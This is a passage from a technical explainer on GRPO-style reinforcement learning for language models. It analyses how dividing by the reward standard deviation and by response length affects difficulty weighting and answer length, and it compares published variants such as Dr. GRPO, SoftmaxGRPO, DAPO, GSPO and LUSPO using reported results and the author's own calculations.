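The division improved sample efficiency for all three, so the model reached a given success rate with less training. The gain was clearest for the third. The theory uses advantages without the division, but the experiments included it because it worked better.

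The first method is ordinary GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. With groups of 16, dividing by the standard deviation can give the hardest and easiest mazes about twice the weight of medium ones, so difficulty weighting may have contributed to the gain. In the other two methods, the division also changes the balance between attempts. If 90 percent of first attempts and 50 percent of second attempts succeed, it multiplies the advantages of first attempts by about 3.3 and those of second attempts by 2 (own calculation).

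This is evidence for keeping the division, but only on one kind of puzzle. It also concerns training speed, so a longer run without the division might have reached the same success rate.

### Choosing the difficulty weight on purpose

A trainer can also maximize log p instead of using GRPO's weighting or equal weights. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al.) argues for this objective and gives a simple estimator for it, which averages ∇ log π over the correct answers in a group and makes no update if there are none.

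The difficulty weight follows in two steps. When a group contains at least one correct answer, the average over the correct ones has expectation ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. A group of size G contains a correct answer with probability 1 − (1−p)^G. The average update is therefore

(1 − (1−p)^G)/p · ∇p.

The weight is close to G for very hard questions and close to 1 for very easy ones. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the corresponding objective, the sum of pass@k/k for k from 1 to G. Sampling more answers therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. As G grows, the objective approaches log p, apart from a constant.

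*SoftmaxGRPO* produces nearly the same weighting in a different way. Each answer's share of the group's total weight is proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is a chosen temperature. The advantage is G times this share, minus 1. In a group of eight with two correct answers and τ = 0.1, each correct answer has almost half the weight, so the advantages are about +3 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. Standard GRPO would give +1.73 and −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, SoftmaxGRPO gives about +0.33 and −1, while GRPO gives +0.58 and −1.73 (own calculation).

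The table compares the methods' difficulty weights for groups of eight, each scaled to equal 1 at p = 0.5 (own calculation).

| p | Mean-only | Standard GRPO | SoftmaxGRPO, τ = 0.1 | Maximum-likelihood estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.42 | 3.88 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.33 | 3.04 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

At this group size, switching from GRPO to either of these methods changes the weights much more than removing the division does, so any effect of difficulty weighting should be easier to detect by comparing GRPO with them.

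*SoftmaxGRPO* compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with groups of 8 answers for GSM8K and Countdown and 16 for DeepMath, a broader set of mathematics questions. The reward was a verifier's mark in one set of runs and the similarity between the model's answer and the reference answer in the other. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | GRPO, verifier | SoftmaxGRPO, verifier | GRPO, similarity | SoftmaxGRPO, similarity |
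|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 75.8 | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| Countdown | 57.7 | 58.1 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| DeepMath | 50.9 | 51.8 | 38.5 | 39.7 |

With a verifier, the gains are only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The spread across seeds in the GSM8K runs by Mroueh and colleagues suggests that random variation between runs could produce gains this small. The gains are larger on all three tasks when the reward measures similarity. A similarity reward can take many values, and GRPO's division may magnify small, unimportant differences between answers, as it did with the formatting reward in Countdown.

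The paper also measured the share of the total gradient from questions of each difficulty. On GSM8K, questions with p of at least 0.9 contributed 36.4 percent under GRPO and 10.0 percent under SoftmaxGRPO. This change is in the predicted direction, but the difference in weights can't explain the whole pattern. The share from questions with p between 0.2 and 0.5 rose from 4.3 to 33.9 percent, while the share from those between 0.5 and 0.7 fell from 40.1 to 11.9 percent. The ratio of these shares therefore changed by a factor of about 27, but the difference in weights could change it by a factor of at most about 2.6 (own calculation). The two trained models may have had different numbers of questions in each range.

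Raising the temperature τ brings SoftmaxGRPO's weighting closer to the mean-only one, and this lowered accuracy in the paper's GSM8K tests. With groups of eight, accuracy fell from 75.0 percent at τ = 0.5 to 61.1 percent at τ = 1 and 52.5 percent at τ = 10. These results are not a fair test of equal weights, because a higher temperature also shrinks the advantages. At p = 0.5 in a large group, the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is about 20 times smaller at τ = 10 than at τ = 0.1 (own calculation). Because the strength of the KL penalty stayed fixed, the penalty has far more influence relative to the reward at high temperatures.

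These comparisons test SoftmaxGRPO against GRPO but leave out mean-only normalization at its usual scale. The paper compares all three on ImageNet. Training without the division again made no meaningful progress, GRPO did better, and SoftmaxGRPO came close to direct maximum-likelihood training. But all the images are about equally hard for an untrained classifier, so at first the division has mostly the same effect as a higher learning rate. The early failure of mean-only training is therefore weak evidence about the effect of weighting examples by difficulty.

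### Why the results might disagree

With plain gradient steps, dividing by the standard deviation acts partly as a higher learning rate. AdamW, the optimizer in the maze and SoftmaxGRPO language-model experiments, cancels most of that effect. But it doesn't fully cancel a factor that changes during training, and the division still weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

The effect of the division also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If every question had the same success probability p, the division would have almost no effect on their relative weights. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.05 and half have p = 0.5. In the one-logit model, the harder half contributes 16 percent of the total update under mean-only normalization. With the division, it contributes 20 percent for groups of eight and 29 percent for groups of 64 (own calculation). A trial with small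 groups or questions of similar difficulty should therefore find little effect from the weighting.

Results also depend on when training stops, because short runs mainly show how fast each method learns. In a short run, dividing by the standard deviation should help most when many questions are very hard, or when the model already answers most questions correctly and has to become more reliable.

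### A comparison that would isolate the difficulty weight

A better experiment would use only right-or-wrong rewards and the same token averaging, clipping and group size in both versions. It would either omit the KL penalty or tune it separately for each version. In the mean-only version, the trainer would multiply all the advantages in a batch by one number so that their root-mean-square size matches GRPO's. The two versions would then differ only in how much weight each question gets. Tuning the learning rate separately for each version would check whether the result depends on that choice of scale.

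Groups of two would be a useful control because, after this rescaling, the two versions give exactly the same advantages, so any difference in their results must be random variation. The researchers could then repeat the comparison with groups of 8 and 64. If difficulty weighting causes a difference, that difference should grow with the group size and nearly disappear when all the training questions have similar success probabilities.

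Two more versions would show which part of GRPO's weighting matters. One would give more weight only to hard questions, and the other only to easy questions. For each version, researchers should track p on the training questions, grouped by their difficulty before training, and pass@1 and pass@k on new questions. Average accuracy alone could hide a gain on hard questions that comes with a loss on easy ones.

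The main obstacle to comparing the two versions is the number of training runs required. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 percentage point, detecting a 1-point difference with 80 percent probability takes about 16 runs of each version (own calculation).

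## How does dividing by response length affect long and short answers?

Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and length normalization, which divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. Length normalization favors short correct answers and long wrong ones. These effects can cancel, so length normalization doesn't necessarily make answers longer on average.

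### One advantage for every token

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one a weight of −0.001. For two correct answers of these lengths with an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001. Each token of the short answer therefore gets ten times the penalty of a token in the long one if the answers are wrong, and ten times the reinforcement if they are correct.

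Liu and colleagues described this "response-level length bias" in March 2025. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by answer length, although the PPO objective does not. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every training text fills the same fixed length, so dividing by it only changes the scale of the loss.

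### The score that replaces the mark

Let L be the number of tokens in an answer. With mean-only normalization, the average update for one question is proportional to

average of ((r − p)/L) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where r is the answer's mark. For any fixed score f(y), the average of f(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) is the gradient of the average score. If we hold p at its current value, the update therefore follows the gradient of

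average of (r − p)/L.

Training then works as if the verifier had scored each answer (r − p)/L instead of r. The table gives this score for two lengths (own calculation).

| Answer | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0090 | +0.0010 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.0009 | +0.0001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0010 | −0.0090 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0001 | −0.0009 |

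At p = 0.9, correcting a 1,000-token wrong answer without changing its length raises its score by 0.001, while lengthening a wrong answer from 100 tokens to 1,000 without correcting it raises its score by 0.0081. At p = 0.1, shortening a correct answer from 1,000 tokens to 100 also raises its score by 0.0081. Correct answers always score higher than wrong ones, so the exact mirror update still raises p (own calculation).

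Subtracting the mean reward normally only reduces noise. With length normalization, it also adds −p times the gradient of the average of 1/L to the update. This term favors longer answers whether or not they are correct. The score also changes with p, and in general no single function of the policy has this update as its gradient everywhere (own calculation).

Dividing by length also changes how much weight each question gets. If every answer to a question has length L, the average update is ∇p/L, so a question with 5,000-token answers gets a tenth of the weight of one with 500-token answers. In groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weights by a factor of at most 1.4, so if hard questions need much longer answers, dividing by length can easily outweigh the extra weight they get from the standard deviation (own calculation).

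### Why the average length may stay the same

Dividing by response length gives each token an equal share of its answer's advantage, so the total weight on an answer equals its advantage, however long the answer is. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the total weight on correct answers always balances the total weight on wrong ones.

To see how this affects length, consider mirror updates with small steps, where each answer's log-probability rises at a speed equal to its score minus the average score. The average length then changes at a speed equal to the covariance of length and score, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Length times score is r − p, which averages to zero, so only the second part remains:

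speed of average length = p(1−p) · (average length) · (u_wrong − u_correct).

Here u_wrong is the average of 1/L over the wrong answers, and u_correct is the same average over the correct ones (own calculation).

If length is unrelated to correctness, u_correct and u_wrong are equal and the average length doesn't change at first. Correct answers get shorter at a rate proportional to 1−p and wrong answers get longer at a rate proportional to p, but these changes cancel in the average because a fraction p of the answers are correct. Once the wrong answers are longer, u_wrong is smaller than u_correct, and the average length starts to fall as the model produces fewer of them (own calculation).

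Without length normalization, the average answer length changes at a speed of p(1−p) times the difference between the average length of correct answers and that of wrong ones. Length normalization can reverse the direction of this change when wrong answers vary a lot in length. Suppose p = 0.5, every correct answer has 300 tokens, half of the wrong answers have 100 tokens, and the other half have 900. Wrong answers then average 500 tokens, so training without length normalization shortens answers at first. With length normalization, answers get longer, because each token in a 100-token wrong answer gets nine times the penalty of a token in a 900-token wrong answer (own calculation).

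Some papers argue that length normalization makes answers longer whenever most of them are wrong. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* to explain an experiment with geometry questions. Training only on questions that the model solved in at most two of eight attempts made its answers much longer and barely improved accuracy. Training only on questions it solved in at least six of eight attempts made answers shorter and improved accuracy.

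But when wrong answers are common, each one has a small advantage, so their total weight still only matches that of the correct answers. Hard questions may also need longer reasoning, in which case answers would grow even without length normalization. The experiment didn't include a run without it, so it can't separate these explanations.

### Does the bias explain why answers grow in training?

Answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning, grew steadily longer during training. Liu and colleagues argue that part of this growth may come from length normalization, though many researchers took the longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on and check its work. Liu and colleagues also found that the trained model reflected more often than its base model, but that reflection was not necessarily associated with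 higher accuracy.

Their main evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which GRPO's answers kept getting longer after Dr. GRPO's had stopped. Answers got longer under both methods at first, so length normalization can't be the only cause. The later difference may come partly from dividing by the standard deviation.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) plots the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown. Under GRPO, correct answers grew slightly, while wrong ones first got shorter and then much longer. Fine-tuning on only the model's correct answers kept both kinds at similar lengths. When training also lowered the probability of wrong answers, they grew much as they did under GRPO.

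These results suggest that training on wrong answers drives the growth. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to sharing one advantage among all tokens and dividing by length, but they did not test training without the division. Park and colleagues found that penalizing wrong answers makes the token that ends an answer less likely, which could also happen without dividing by length.

The average wrong answer can also get longer because the model fails fewer easy questions as it improves. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, easy ones get 200-token answers, hard ones get 600-token answers, and the model at first fails half of each. Its wrong answers average 400 tokens. If training cuts failures on easy questions to 10 percent and leaves the hard ones at 50 percent, the average rises to 533 tokens, though no answer has become longer (own calculation). The methods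 that Samineni and colleagues compared reached accuracies between 54 and 71 percent, so this effect may also explain some of the difference in answer length between them.

Training on only one kind of answer gives a clearer test. When the trainer uses only wrong answers, there are no correct answers to offset their weights. If length is unrelated to correctness, the average length should then grow with length normalization but stay the same with a constant divisor (own calculation).

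Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran a similar experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with standard GRPO and with the correction proposed by Liu and colleagues. They measured accuracy with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens per answer. Models that write longer answers should lose more accuracy under the lower limit. The table gives this loss in percentage points.

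| Answers used for training | Exam | Standard GRPO | Length bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only | AIME 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Wrong only | AMC 2023 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Correct only | AIME 2024 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Correct only | AMC 2023 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With either method, the model trained on wrong answers depended more on long outputs, and removing the length bias reduced the difference only a little. Accuracy at full length changed by less than 2 points. Mu and colleagues conclude that their findings about correct and wrong answers don't depend on the bias. The lost accuracy is only an indirect measure of length, but the result suggests that training on wrong answers favors long outputs mostly for reasons other than the length bias.

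*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured answer lengths directly, but its sample is too small to settle the question. Between step 100 and late in GRPO training, correct answers stayed at an average of 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The test used 100 GSM8K questions, and the paper's GRPO models solve more than 80 percent of that dataset, so the averages for wrong answers probably come from 20 answers or fewer (own calculation).

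*Ring-Zero* (2026), on reinforcement learning for a trillion-parameter model, found that answers also kept getting longer on easy questions that the model got right on its first attempt. In most groups for such questions, every answer gets the same reward, so there is no reward-driven update. The growth must therefore come largely from training on other questions, which the one-question formulas leave out. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but brought little extra reward.

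GRPO can also make answers shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shortened them almost to nothing, apparently because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning.

### When clipping upsets the balance

The balance between correct and wrong answers can fail in GSPO, the variant of GRPO that clips whole answers. GSPO's importance ratio for an answer y is

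s(y) = (π(y|x)/π_old(y|x))^(1/L).

Differentiating this ratio produces a factor of 1/L, so GSPO has the same length normalization as GRPO without an explicit division in its objective.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the length bias is "not very significant" in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. In GSPO, clipping removes many more tokens from the update than it does in GRPO. The upward clipping margin is usually wider than the downward one, so clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favors the short ones.

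The score formula supports this argument. If clipping removed every wrong answer and length were unrelated to correctness, the average length would still fall. With a constant divisor, it would stay the same (own calculation).

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B several times, changing only the loss between runs. Its answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. When they added harder mathematics questions to the training data, answers got longer under GSPO too, so the data can reverse the effect of the loss. They didn't train GRPO without length normalization, so only the balance argument supports their claim that the bias is small without it.

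The proposed remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term in the GSPO objective by the answer's length, which cancels the factor 1/L. The table compares LUSPO with GSPO on text-only models.

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | Average score, GSPO | Average score, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

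On six benchmarks with images, LUSPO averaged 45.6 percent, compared with 44.0 for GRPO and 43.6 for GSPO. LUSPO's gains over GSPO are substantial, especially on the larger text model, but its advantage over GRPO is small.

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained models with various length penalties and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate response length. On AIME 2024, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7 percent with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5 percent when it was trained without a penalty and its responses exceeded 12,000 tokens. As responses got longer, the model's most frequent final answer was correct on more questions, but individual attempts gave a different one more often.

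### Other ways to average the loss

Each rule calculates a token's weight by dividing the answer's advantage by a different quantity. For example, a group might have two correct answers, of 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens. Standard GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer an advantage of −1. The table shows how each rule converts these advantages into token weights (own calculation).

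| Divisor | Token weight, 100-token wrong answer | Token weight, 1,000-token wrong answer | Total for correct answers | Total for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's own length (GRPO) | −0.0100 | −0.0010 | +2 | −2 |
| A constant, here 1,000 | −0.0010 | −0.0010 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| The group's average length (DAPO) | −0.0027 | −0.0027 | +1.07 | −2.93 |
| The average length of answers with the same mark | −0.0018 | −0.0018 | +2 | −2 |
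| None (LUSPO, first gradient step) | −1 | −1 | +400 | −1,100 |

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the response length, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. This gives exactly the policy gradient, apart from scale. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) uses this approach for a vision model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in its training, better answers tend to be shorter, so dividing by response length would teach the model to list too few objects.

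DAPO adds up the loss over all tokens in a group and divides by the number of tokens. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the code can differ from GRPO's by a single line. The guide's version averages over every token in the batch.

Averaging length over the batch gives every token equal weight, whether its question has long or short answers, while averaging within each group gives less weight to tokens from questions with long answers. Small groups keep some of the original bias, because a long answer raises the average length of its group. In a group of 16 whose other answers average 300 tokens, a token in a 100-token wrong answer still gets 1.2 times the weight of one in a 1,000-token wrong answer. In a group of two, it gets 3.25 times the weight (own calculation).

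Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Balanced Aggregation* that averaging over all tokens gives wrong answers too much total weight when they are longer. In their training runs with this rule, the loss stayed well above zero, while under GRPO's rule it stayed close to zero. They propose averaging correct and wrong answers separately, then combining the two averages in proportion to the number of answers of each kind. This restores the balance between the total weights of correct and wrong answers without favoring short answers over long ones of the same kind.

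All-token averaging and balanced aggregation both give one weight to every token in a group's correct answers and another to every token in its wrong answers. In large groups, the average update is then a positive multiple of ∇p even if the totals don't balance (own calculation), so the imbalance doesn't bias the update's direction. Balancing can still reduce noise, change how clipping affects the update, and change the weights of different questions.

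### Comparing the rules in training

Huang and colleagues compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics questions, training for 500 steps with groups of 16. The table shows peak and final average accuracy on six benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and training questions | Own length | All tokens in the group | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, 34.5 | 36.0, 33.6 | 36.3, 34.2 |
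| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, 31.7 | 35.4, 32.9 | 34.2, 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, 44.8 | 48.8, 43.6 | 49.3, 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, 46.1 | 48.4, 43.5 | 48.8, 46.4 |

Averaged over the four settings, peak accuracy was almost the same for all three rules, between 41.9 and 42.2 percent. Final accuracy was 39.3 percent for GRPO's rule, 38.4 for all-token averaging and 40.2 for balanced aggregation (own calculation).

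Huang and colleagues conclude that all-token averaging suits models whose answers vary widely in length, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that GRPO's rule suits models whose wrong answers are much longer than their correct ones, such as Qwen3-1.7B. The accuracies fit this only roughly, since GRPO's rule ended with higher accuracy in one of the two Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, and several of the differences are about a point or less.

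Nohara and colleagues also found that large variation in answer length makes GRPO's rule less reliable. The rule was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where wrong answers became much longer than correct ones, but stable on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Early in training, the standard deviation of answer length within a question was 1.10 times the average length for the first model and 0.45 times for the second. If lengths follow a lognormal distribution, correct answers shorten and wrong ones lengthen at speeds proportional to the square of this ratio. Relative to each model's learning speed, the bias would then be about six times as strong on the first model (own calculation).

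*Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) reports a similar advantage for all-token averaging outside ordinary left-to-right language models. With all-token averaging, training converged faster and had fewer loss spikes than with GRPO's rule, though the final difference was slight.

There is still a reason to include length somewhere in the update. Suk and Duan's condition requires smaller steps for longer answers, and dividing by a constant doesn't make the steps shrink as answers get longer.

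Dividing by the average length over the whole batch would shrink the token weights as answers grow, without favoring short answers over long ones in the same batch. With mean-only normalization, the average update would then be very nearly proportional to the gradient of average success (own calculation). The benefit may be small, because AdamW already cancels most changes in the gradient's overall size.
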